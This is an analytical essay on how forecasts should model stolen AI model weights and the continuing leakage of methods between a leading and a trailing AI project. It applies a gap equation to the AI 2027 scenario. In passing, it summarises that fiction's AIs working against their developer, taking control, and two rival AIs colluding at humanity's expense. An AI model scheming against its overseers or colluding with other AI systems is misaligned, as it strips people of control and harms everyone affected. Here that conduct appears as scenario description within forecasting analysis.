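# Stolen model weights and continuing leakage of methods in AI takeoff forecasts

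## What a follower can take from a leading AI project

Forecasts of fast AI progress usually feature a leader, the most advanced AI project of the day, and a follower, a company or country trying to catch up. The follower does its own research but can also take things from the leader, and forecasters have to decide what it takes and how often. Snapshot theft is the copying of a model at one moment. Six months after copying the leader's best model, a follower has a six-month-old model and whatever it built with that model's help, while the leader has made further progress. Continuing leakage is a steady flow of methods, whether through spies, publications, departing employees or guesses based on the leader's products. A follower that learns the leader's methods every month but never gets hold of a model keeps its knowledge fairly current, but it must train every model itself, on its own chips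 and with its own staff.

The choice matters a good deal in takeoff scenarios, which are dated stories of how AI might go from doing all of the coding or other intellectual work that people do to being vastly better than any human. AI Futures Project published one such scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They wanted a story concrete enough that other people could point to the place where they think it goes wrong. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and gets from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, while a fictional Chinese project, DeepCent, trails behind and steals from it. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and AIs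 with goals of their own take control. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to fix its AIs, and humans stay in charge.

The title *AI 2027* has misled people about how confident its authors were. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that on the big points, such as timing and government involvement, they tried to write down what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew to be individually improbable. When they published, 2027 was roughly the year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The medians were later than the most likely year because of a long tail of late possibilities. By January 2026 they had slipped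 to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project posted an update saying in its title that the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI speeds up its own improvement, looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. Readers can judge whether the scenario's account of catching up is consistent whatever they think of these dates.

Another simplification, which bears more directly on theft, is that OpenBrain leads alone, with other companies three to nine months behind. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024, and that changing the assumption later would have required changes throughout the story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. A close race would presumably help a follower, which could learn from several companies near the frontier and would lose less when any one of them tightened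 its security.

### The inputs to AI progress

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, traces modern AI capabilities to three inputs. Compute is the processing power available for training and running models and for testing research ideas. Data is the text, code and other material a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model.

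Better algorithms, like extra chips, let a project train more capable models. The RAND team reports that between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Training compute for the most advanced models was growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew roughly fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, algorithms account for about two fifths of that growth. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about half, which is close to this estimate.

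A follower can buy or smuggle chips but cannot copy them. It can copy datasets, which may well be valuable, but the forecasts have concentrated on the finished model and the methods behind it.

### Weights and insights

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The weights form a single large file, which in *AI 2027* is about 10 terabytes for Agent-3, OpenBrain's model of early 2027. Nobody can memorize a file that size, and few people at the company need a copy, so the developer can keep it on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

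Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building better AI from given resources. *AI 2027* calls them algorithmic secrets. The RAND team includes new model designs, training recipes, ways of cleaning data and tricks for running a finished model cheaply, but excludes the weights, the raw datasets and anything already generally known.

The Chinchilla result, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, is a familiar example. Training cost depends roughly on the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it is trained on, so a developer can halve the model and double the text for about the same cost. DeepMind found that many developers should have been training smaller models on more text. It published the finding, but if it had kept it secret, one careless sentence in conversation would have been enough to reveal most of it.

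Important insights are not reliably bigger or more complicated than trivial ones, so size does not protect them. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Some insights are large, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. But the same recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of a dozen engineers, and it can leak from any of them. Many engineers need the recipe to do their jobs. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with employees of other AI companies at a time when the government already considers the weights well secured. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a product without stealing anything, as when a company releases a model that visibly reasons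 before it answers.

Using what one has taken is another matter. A thief with the weights needs chips and competent engineers, and then has a working model without doing any further research. A thief with a training recipe has to carry it out, which takes compute, data and skilled people. In *AI 2027* Russian spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets and get little from them, because Russia has no notable AGI project in which to use them. (The RAND team points out that such a thief could still sell the secrets to someone better equipped.)

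The Chinese company DeepSeek used good methods to get more out of a limited supply of chips, but it still needed a great many of them, and people easily exaggerate its savings. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training that, by public accounts, used about a tenth of the compute and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this as a case of algorithms offsetting a hardware disadvantage. They also note that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware well above $500 million.

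A follower with the means to use an insight can benefit from it for longer than from any model. The RAND team imagines an adversary who learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers, before its inventors described it in public. The adversary would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every language model it went on to train. A forecaster still cannot assume that a stolen method keeps its value indefinitely, because better methods replace it and other people discover it independently. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

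The RAND team observes that someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the innovations that went into them, so a single theft also brings a batch of insights, none newer than the model. A forecast that treats the theft only as a gain in capability omits this gain in know-how.

Distillation also lets a developer learn from a model without holding its weights, by training a weaker model to imitate its outputs. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini, and a follower can use it on a rival's model if it can obtain enough of that model's answers.

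### Why a copied model speeds up research

RAND's researchers contrast weights, which let a thief use one particular model, with insights, which let the thief build new ones. This seems right for a model that only answers customers' questions, but less clearly right for one that can do AI research. A follower that steals such a model can use it to write code, set up experiments and look for errors, running as many copies as its chips allow. In the *AI 2027* story, stealing the weights of Agent-1 in early 2026 would already let China do research nearly 50% faster. A year earlier, the worst OpenBrain had to fear was the leak of its algorithmic secrets.

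The figure is an AI R&D progress multiplier, AI 2027's term for how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without. The measure covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so very large amounts of AI labour can produce modest multipliers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 estimates are equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but its algorithmic progress goes only four times faster because extra coders help less and less when they all have to wait for the same chips.

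A project that steals the leader's model weights but has fewer chips will get a smaller research speedup from them than the leader does, because it can run fewer copies of the model and test fewer of their ideas.

The multipliers in a takeoff forecast apply only to algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace and each input supplies half of progress, a multiplier of 4 speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of 2.5, which the AI Futures Project rounds to "roughly 2x". The multipliers also describe speed relative to human researchers, who would eventually run out of discoveries too. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress hit diminishing returns and physical limits. A leader that reaches those limits first has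 to slow down, and a follower could then close some of the gap without stealing anything.

### Calendar lag and capability gap

"Two months behind" can describe very different situations. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Capability gap is the amount of algorithmic progress between them, measured in years of research by humans without AI help. While AI contributes little to research, the two numbers are about the same and people use them interchangeably. As AI speeds up research, the same calendar lag corresponds to a larger capability gap.

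If a follower is two months behind and the leader has worked at a multiplier of 1.5 during those months, the capability gap is three months of human research. If the leader has worked at 25, the gap is fifty months. The second case is close to August 2027 in *AI 2027*, when DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. The gap in the story must be somewhat smaller, because OpenBrain reached 25 only gradually. If both multipliers then stayed fixed and DeepCent learned nothing more from OpenBrain, DeepCent would need five months to do the fifty months of research and reach OpenBrain's August level. Its lag would by then have grown from two months to five.

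Observers outside the companies have trouble measuring even the lag, because they can see when a model is released but not when it first worked. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true lag was longer, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something about as good as R1 well before the launch.

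## How to model a single theft and a continuing leak

The gap between two AI projects changes for three reasons: the leader makes progress, the follower makes its own progress, and some of what the leader knows reaches the follower. The equation below combines all three. Its round numbers are invented for illustration and should not be used in forecasts. The closest published model is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper about whether rival powers could sustain a pause in AI development. Gan's model does not include theft, so the results here about theft are extensions, as are those about a follower that only copies.

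### The gap equation

Let G be the capability gap, in years of research by unaided humans, the unit that AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* also uses. Let r_L and r_F be the paces at which the leader and the follower advance by their own efforts, in years of research per calendar year. Finally, let k be the leak rate, the share of the gap that the follower picks up from the leader per year. Then

dG/dt = r_L − r_F − kG

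The leader's work widens the gap, and the follower's work narrows it. Leakage narrows it further, and does so faster when the gap is wide, because the follower then has more to learn. The gap stops changing when leakage exactly offsets the difference in pace, which happens at

G* = (r_L − r_F)/k

Suppose r_L = 1, r_F = 0.5 and k = 1. The steady gap is half a year of research, and since the leader does one year of research per year, the follower is six months behind. The follower makes half of its progress through its own research and half by copying the leader, so both move at the same speed. It copies continuously but never catches up, because if it got closer it would have less to copy.

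Leakage shrinks the gap in proportion to its remaining size. At a leak rate of 1 per year, leakage alone would leave 37% of the original gap after a year.

Gan derives the same equation and the same steady gap for a leader that moves at a constant pace, and adds a condition for overtaking. As long as the leader's pace stays at or above r_F, the follower never overtakes it, because the leak shrinks to zero as the gap closes. Some older models include chance or bargaining, which the gap equation leaves out. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), knowledge grows partly by chance, so the country that starts behind may come out ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) let the leader share discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to avoid one kind of technology. Because the gap equation has no element of chance, it can describe the average drift of a race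 but not the odds that the follower wins.

### How a stolen model ages

Now suppose that at time T the follower steals the leader's best model, and that it can use the model and build on it as well as the leader can. (This is generous to the thief.) The gap drops to G0, which is zero if the copy is up to date. From then on

G(t) = G* + (G0 − G*)e^(−k(t−T))

With the numbers above, the gap is 0.20 years of research after six months, 0.32 after a year and 0.43 after two years, and then continues to rise toward 0.5. Without the theft it would have stayed at 0.5. So the theft is worth half a year of research on the first day, 0.30 years after six months and 0.18 after a year. Its value halves every ln 2/k years, which is a little over eight months here.

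The theft immediately gave the follower a batch of things it would have learned later anyway, so for a while there was less left to leak. The follower has not forgotten anything in the meantime.

If nothing leaks, the gap after the theft is simply

G(t) = G0 + (r_L − r_F)(t − T)

which comes to 0.25 after six months and 0.50 after a year. The follower is then as far behind as it was on the day of the theft, and it is tempting to conclude that the theft has worn off. But without the theft the gap would have doubled to 1.0 over that year. The follower is half a year of research better off than it would have been, and it stays half a year better off for as long as the two paces hold. To judge what a theft achieved, a forecaster has to compare the follower with the same follower had it stolen nothing. Comparing it with the leader gives a different answer.

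Leakage helps the follower but makes any single theft matter less, because the two partly substitute for each other. A forecaster who estimates each benefit separately and adds them will count some of the same know-how twice.

A follower that only ran the stolen model would be six months behind the leader again within six months. The figure of 0.20 assumes that the follower instead builds on the stolen model, while continuing to do research and learn from the leader.

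### Finding the leak rate

The leak rate determines how long a theft matters, but it is hard to infer from the calendar lag, the most visible fact about the race. Many combinations of the follower's own research and leakage produce a steady six-month lag behind a leader with a pace of 1. These combinations would lead to very different outcomes after a theft or if the leader stopped.

| Follower's own pace | Leak rate per year | Time for a theft's benefit to halve | Time to catch a leader that stops |
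|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 months | never quite |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| 1 | 0 | never | 6 months |

The last column uses Gan's formula for the time a follower takes to catch a halted leader, ln(1 + kG/r_F)/k. A follower that relies on copying slows down as it gets closer, because it runs out of new things to copy and has only its own research left, while one that relies on its own research keeps going at full speed. If we knew the catch-up time, we could tell how much the follower depends on the leak.

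Nobody has tested how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader halted, but some forecasters have guessed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing American AI development, estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. In the simple model, a six-month lead (the midpoint) and a twelve-month catch-up imply that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader, at a leak rate of roughly 1.6 per year, including distillation. A theft would then lose half its value in about five months.

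These results depend heavily on the guesses. With the same twelve-month catch-up, a four-month lead implies a share of 94% and a leak rate of 2.8, while an eight-month lead implies 58% and 0.9. Gan also fits a fuller version, in which research speeds up on both sides as models improve. In that version, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, a leak rate of about 1.3 per year, and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Gan says that the model implies this share and that nobody has measured it.

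A second published model uses a much slower leak rate. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report on whether an early lead in AI can become permanent economic dominance, models two competing economies whose technology gap closes by itself at up to 30% per year. At 14% per year, half the gap would remain after five years. Sytsma bases the range on how quickly ordinary research and development loses value across an economy. That seems a poor guide to AI laboratories that poach each other's staff and study each other's products every few weeks. Gan's rate fits that setting better, but it rests on one group's guess about a halt that has not happened. A careful forecast would probably test leak rates from about 0.5 to 3 and report how much the result changes.

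A constant leak rate is a doubtful assumption in any scenario where the leader tightens its security. In the first example, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the steady gap from half a year to a full year. But the gap grows slowly, reaching 0.70 years after one year and 0.82 after two, because better security doesn't remove what the follower has already learned. The steady gap under the new security therefore overstates the gap in a scenario that lasts only a year or two. Security also affects only one of the follower's sources of progress. In Gan's fuller model, halving the leak rate lengthens the time to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead lengthens it to 13.5.

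### When the leader speeds up

So far the leader has moved at a constant pace. In a takeoff it accelerates, and calendar lag and capability gap come apart.

Let the leader's pace grow as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate per year, and take a follower that does no research of its own and only copies. The leader's accumulated progress is L = e^(gt)/g. The follower's progress, F, grows at k(L − F). After a while the follower settles into holding a fixed share of everything the leader has achieved, and putting that share into the equation gives

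share held = k/(k + g)

To find the lag, ask how long ago the leader had only that much. The leader's total was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) at a time τ years ago, so

calendar lag = ln(1 + g/k)/g

With a leak rate of 2 per year the results are as follows.

| Growth rate of leader's pace (g) | Time for the pace to double | Calendar lag | Share of leader's progress held |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | very long | 6 months | nearly all |
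| 1 | 8.3 months | 4.9 months | 67% |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | 50% |
| 4.83 | 1.7 months | 3.1 months | 29% |

At a growth rate of 4.83, the pace rises fivefold every four months, roughly as OpenBrain's does in mid-2027 in *AI 2027*. The leak rate is the same in every row. Going down the table, the follower appears to be catching up if its lag is measured in calendar time, but falling behind if the lag is measured in knowledge.

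The formulas describe a settled pattern, and this example follows one case through the transition to it. The leader has worked at a pace of 1 for years, and the copying follower is six months behind, a gap of half a year of research. Then the leader's pace starts growing exponentially at a rate of 4.83 per year. After four months its pace is 5, and the follower is five months behind, with a gap of 0.9 years of research. After eight months the leader's pace is 25, and the follower is only 3.2 months behind, but the gap is 3.75 years of research. Someone comparing release dates would report that the follower had nearly halved the lead, even though the capability gap had grown more than sevenfold.

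An accelerating leader was much less advanced even a few months ago, so the follower does not have to know very much to match the leader's level at that time. If the leader stopped accelerating and continued at a pace of 25, the lag would gradually return to six months and the gap would keep widening, to 12.5 years of research.

An essay in Lawfare argues that knowledge is leaky and that acceleration by the leader often helps its competitors catch up sooner. In this model, acceleration by the leader shortens the lag but does not narrow the gap. It could do both if it also raised the leak rate, for example because the leader released more products for others to study. That is a separate assumption, and a leader that kept its best models to itself would tend to lower the leak rate instead.

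A government needs the lag if it wants to know how much time will pass between the first model able to design a dangerous weapon and a rival's equivalent, and the gap if it wants to know how the two sides' best models would compare on a given day. It is a mistake to draw conclusions about the gap from the lag, or to assume that a lag from an earlier, slower period will stay the same during a takeoff. A fixed six-month lag behind an accelerating leader implies that leakage is getting weaker, and a forecaster who believes this should say so.

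### A stolen model that does research

The account of theft above changed only the gap, but stealing a model that can do AI research also changes the follower's pace. Suppose the leader moves at 1.5 because its own AI already helps, the follower moves at 0.5 without such help, and k is 1. Immediately after a theft the gap is zero. If the follower's pace stays at 0.5, the gap a year later is 0.63. If the stolen model makes the follower's research 50% faster, its pace rises to 0.75 and the gap is 0.47. Leaving out the speedup therefore overstates the gap by a third. The speedup counts as a benefit of the theft only until the follower would have had an equally good research model by other means, so a forecaster should not apply it indefinitely.

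There is a more general version of this point, and it can overturn the conclusion that a theft's effect fades. If better models make for faster research, a wider gap in capability also means a wider gap in pace. Let s be the extra pace that the leader gains over the follower for each year of gap. The gap equation becomes

dG/dt = c − (k − s)G

where c is the difference in pace that would remain if the two sides were level. The benefit of a theft now fades at the rate k − s instead of k. With k = 1 and s = 0.5, it takes nearly 17 months to halve instead of eight. If s is larger than k, there is no steady gap at all. Any lead feeds on itself, and a theft that narrows the gap early on is worth more with every month that passes.

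Both published models include a similar effect. In Gan's, research becomes ten times as productive between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it outdoes top human experts in every field. A follower that jumped ahead by theft would therefore do its own research faster, but still at only 13% of the pace of a leader with the same capability on the same date. In Sytsma's, the technology gap can add to its own growth by up to 50% per year. To get that figure, Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the gap and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader after imitation. Those two fractions are only assumptions, but they largely determine whether leads shrink or grow in the model.

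A forecaster who ignores this feedback will treat early thefts as irrelevant too soon. The error is small in a slow period but serious if the theft happens just before AI starts doing most of the research.

### Time to get a model running

Getting a stolen model to run takes time, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. If the leader's pace is 1, a two-month delay leaves the stolen model 0.17 years of research out of date on the first day it runs.

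How much installation time matters depends on the follower's calendar lag. If installing the stolen model takes as long as the lag, the follower's own models will have reached the same level by the time it works, and the theft was pointless. With a three-month installation, a follower that is six months behind loses about half of the gain it hoped for. In the accelerating case above, where the lag is about three months, it would lose almost all of it. Forecasts that assume a thief can use a model on the day of the theft therefore overstate the theft's value, especially in the fastest scenarios.

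The leak depends partly on when the leader releases its models. Followers can learn from a product only once it is on the market, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competing AI firms deciding whether to slow down, includes such a delay. In its model, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

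The copying model can absorb the delay easily. If the follower sees only what the leader had D years ago, the calendar lag grows by exactly D, and the share of the leader's progress that it holds shrinks by a factor of e^(−gD). With k = 2, g = 4.83 and a two-month delay, the lag goes from three months to five, and the share from 29% to 13%. A forecaster who measures the lag between public models and treats it as the lag between the projects will miss this. (A spy inside the company does not have to wait for the release, so the correction applies only to what leaks through products and publications.)

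### Chips

The leak rate in the equation measures how fast a follower learns methods and puts them to use, and using a method takes compute. If a follower has only enough compute to adopt half of what it learns, the effective leak rate falls from 1 to 0.5 and the steady gap doubles.

*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's defence of the view in *AI 2027* that China stays behind, relies on this distinction. It accepts that algorithmic secrets leak constantly in all directions, but argues that China still doesn't catch up because it has much less compute. In its forecast, the Chinese national project has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the leading American project has 15% to 20%.

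A follower with half the leader's chips would stay behind even if it knew everything the leader knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the follower would need methods about eight months ahead of the leader's to make up for the missing chips. The gap G covers only algorithms, so this shortfall comes on top of it, and no value of k will remove it. A forecast that models only the spread of methods will therefore predict convergence that the hardware does not allow. Sytsma keeps a separate hardware gap for a similar reason, and finds that scarce chips can protect the leader's position, rather than help the follower catch up, if the leader earns more from its AI and spends the money on more chips.

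### Methods hidden in the weights

The leader starts with two advantages over the thief. It can run a better model, and it has better methods for training the next one. Stealing the weights closes the first gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief can also recover some of the methods from the weights, so the theft narrows the second gap too, but it is unclear by how much. The reset to G0 assumed that the theft closes both gaps.

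The effect of a theft depends heavily on what share of the methods the follower recovers from the weights. The figures below assume a steady lag of six months and a leader at a pace of 1, as in the first example, and ignore any speedup from using the stolen model in research. If the follower recovers none of the methods, it has a current model that it could not have trained, but its methods are still six months behind. After six months they are good enough to produce a model of the same quality, so the theft no longer has any effect and the gap is back at 0.5. If it recovers all the methods, the gap at six months is 0.20, as before. If it recovers half of the methods it was missing, the stolen model remains its best for about four months, until its own improved methods produce a better one. In that case the gap is 0.35 at six months and 0.41 after a year.

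In this example, the common shortcut of setting the gap to zero and letting both sides continue from there gives the largest possible benefit from a theft. Assuming the follower learns nothing from the model it receives gives the smallest. It is especially hard to estimate where the benefit falls between these two extremes when the theft happens late in a scenario, because AI may by then be reverse-engineering the stolen model.

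## How AI 2027 describes China catching up

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent catches up through both theft and leakage. It steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and never gets another, but spies keep passing it OpenBrain's methods until August. After that, it has little besides its own research and chips. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, so everything before then happens in both.

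### 2026: a six-month lag and a decision to wait

In the middle of 2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. It does impressive research, but American export controls have left it short of chips, and those it has are a mix of smuggled, older and Chinese-made hardware. Spies already steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets at a constant low level. The six-month gap therefore reflects DeepCent's own research, leaked methods and limited compute, before any theft of weights.

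In AI 2027, this lag grows. China's models are weaker, so it falls further behind on algorithms. Agent-1 already makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster, and DeepCent has no model as good. This is the feedback described earlier, in which better models lead to faster research.

Beijing responds first with compute and research. The General Secretary, who had been suspicious of software companies, starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing work already under way. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their datacentres, so that one site might run a large training job while another tests research ideas. Most new chips go to a single guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. These steps take nothing from OpenBrain, but they probably make leakage more useful, because a secret that a spy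 brings to one Chinese company now reaches all the others, along with the chips to test it.

Stealing the weights is much harder than stealing secrets. Chinese intelligence thinks it can do it with its spies' help, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, which OpenBrain might by then protect too well for them to steal.

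China waits to steal a model from OpenBrain, and by the scenario's numbers, waiting increases what it can gain. OpenBrain's research multiplier is about 1.5 in mid-2026, so a six-month lag is worth at most nine months of human research. By early 2027 the multiplier is 3, and the same lag could be worth up to eighteen months. This assumes that DeepCent is still six months behind at that point, for which AI 2027 gives no figure. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario with the same fictional companies, DeepCent is more than six months behind just before it steals Agent-2. By waiting, DeepCent also goes more than half a year without a research assistant it might have had.

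### February 2027: the theft

OpenBrain starts 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. It decides not to release the model, and limits knowledge of the model's full abilities to about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials. Several people on OpenBrain's project are spies, often coerced ones with family in China. They leak information before the theft and help direct it, because they can tell Beijing which model is worth its one attempt to steal. In both the full scenario and the short version on its website, China steals the weights because it is falling behind in software progress.

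The theft succeeds, but OpenBrain detects it at once. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and makes preventing further thefts their first priority. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage because 40% of China's AI compute is now at the guarded site, which has no outside connections.

DeepCent's stolen copy of Agent-2 is slightly out of date almost immediately, because OpenBrain updates the model's weights every day. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3 and a multiplier of 4. By August, though, DeepCent has tested its copy, put it to work and trained it further, so its own research now builds on the stolen model.

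The stolen model also gives DeepCent more usable compute. DeepCent's chips are of different makes, which are hard to connect and need different software, so its training code is complicated, slow and prone to failure. Fixing this takes mostly effort and testing, which the AI Futures Project considers an ideal job for Agent-2. Within about a month, DeepCent keeps its chips running and busy almost as well as the American companies do. It still has only about half of OpenBrain's processing power, but it wastes less of that power than before. A forecast that treats theft purely as a jump in capability would miss this gain. The gain is one-off because DeepCent can't get much more out of the same chips once they are busy.

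### May to August 2027: the last spy

By May, American officials are satisfied that the weights are secure for now, but they worry about the methods. They require a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Most employees get one quickly, and the company sidelines or fires some of the rest. It loses relatively little by this because AI already does so much of the work. The screening misses one spy, who is not a Chinese national and keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing. AI 2027 leaves the spy's motive open. The spy may be a blackmail victim or a sympathiser, or may even believe that the secrets are going to another country.

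In August the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the spy. By then China knows the capabilities and design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, which OpenBrain will not have until September. China could not have learned about either model from the stolen Agent-2. DeepCent can keep using this knowledge after losing its source, but it doesn't have the models themselves, so it now has to train its own.

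The AI Futures Project puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain at this point, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. The two-month lag is consistent with these multipliers, since OpenBrain's was 10 in June, but the match is slightly too close. DeepCent has fewer chips, so it should need a somewhat better model than OpenBrain had in June to reach a multiplier of 10.

AI 2027 also says that DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is 40% of OpenBrain's 25, so "half" may just be rounded. But the multipliers measure only the speedup from AI. If DeepCent's shortage of chips would make it slower than OpenBrain even without AI, its true pace is below 40% of OpenBrain's. For its pace to be exactly half, DeepCent's researchers would have to be 25% faster than OpenBrain's when neither side used AI, which is hard to believe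 given that DeepCent has fewer chips. Anyone rebuilding the forecast should probably try 50%, 40% and a value below 40%.

In July, OpenBrain's American rivals release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them roughly six months behind. Release dates slightly overstate this gap, but DeepCent is still much closer to OpenBrain than they are. The rivals also benefit from leaked methods, but they have not stolen Agent-2 or pooled their chips. This suggests that the theft and the pooling explain a good part of how DeepCent cuts its lag from six months to two, though AI 2027 does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

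It is less clear that leakage stops in August. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that companies will still be learning each other's secrets in the crucial period of 2027 and 2028. It says a strict enough crackdown would slow research, because many researchers would quit if they had to live on a military base without phones. One way to reconcile this with *AI 2027* is to read August as the end of successful Chinese spying inside OpenBrain, but not of all leakage. Outsiders can still study Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain has been selling since July, and in October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about Agent-4. *AI 2027* doesn't describe DeepCent using either to improve its methods, but a forecaster who sets the leak rate to zero from August is assuming more than the AI Futures Project seems to.

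### September and October 2027: the lag as a reason not to pause

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to stop using the model and go back to Agent-3, which would design a more transparent successor. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. They fear that pausing while DeepCent continues would give China the lead, and with it control over the future.

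In October, a committee of company and government representatives hears the same argument. DeepCent is still two months behind. Those who want to continue say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government can negotiate a last-minute treaty or sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes.

In AI 2027, China remains two months behind OpenBrain in August, September and October, but the capability gap grows. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August, so its August lead was worth between 20 and 50 months of human research. In September the multiplier reaches about 50. Two months of work at a multiplier between 25 and 50 equals between 50 and 100 months of human research, so the gap has roughly doubled.

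OpenBrain might also keep some of its two-month lead after a two-month pause. On the August figures, DeepCent would need up to five months to catch up if OpenBrain stopped. OpenBrain's leaders could have argued that even five months was too little, but they would have needed a different argument, since a pause of two or three months might then have left them ahead.

### The gap in the two endings

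In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 had said in August that the gap was more likely to lengthen than shorten, and in November DeepCent is three months behind. The ending gives no lag in months after that. OpenBrain has Agent-5 by November, and China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause, which the Americans reject because they are winning. In early 2028, DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman, and by the middle of the year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. The two systems eventually make a deal with each other at humanity's expense, so China's position in the race no longer affects the outcome.

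In the slowdown ending, the vote is instead 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a more transparent model with a multiplier of only about 20, lower than OpenBrain had in August. By December DeepCent has an AI of similar ability. It has caught up without stealing another model, because it kept working while OpenBrain switched to a weaker one. Safer-2, which OpenBrain has in January 2028, roughly matches the October version of Agent-4, so the change of course set the company back about three months, more than its two-month lead.

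OpenBrain then regains a lead through compute. The government has shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five main American rivals and sold OpenBrain most of their chips, which leaves it with five times as much compute as DeepCent. In February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, even though, according to the AI Futures Project, American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. DeepCent's multiplier is now 75% of OpenBrain's, compared with 40% in August, when the difference in chips was much smaller. Presumably this is because the two were level only two months earlier and OpenBrain's larger stock of chips has not yet had time to widen the gap, so the ratio of multipliers at any one moment is a poor guide to how much compute matters.

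In April 2028, some of OpenBrain's safety researchers beg for more time before the company relies on a superintelligent model. The company goes ahead, again because DeepCent is close behind.

### Which lag to use

The AI Futures Project and its members have described DeepCent's lag in several ways, and they do not all agree.

| Where | Period | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|
| Story, before the endings | Mid-2026 | About 6 months behind |
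| Story, before the endings | August to October 2027 | 2 months behind |
| Race ending | November 2027 | 3 months behind |
| Slowdown ending | December 2027 | About level |
| Slowdown ending | February 2028 | Close behind, with a multiplier of 150 against 200 |
| An author's comment on an online forum | Through 2027 | 2–3 months behind |
| *Why America Wins* | Through 2028 | 3–6 months behind |

The forum comment fits the story from August 2027 onwards. The essay fits less well, even though the AI Futures Project presents its figure as a description of the scenario. A range of three to six months covers mid-2026 and November 2027, but it misses the three months in which OpenBrain and the government decide whether to pause. The essay also has China never fully closing the gap, which is true of the race ending only. The team may simply have been summarising several years loosely. (Its August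 2026 estimate that China trails by four to eight months is about the real world, and is no help in deciding what happens in the story.)

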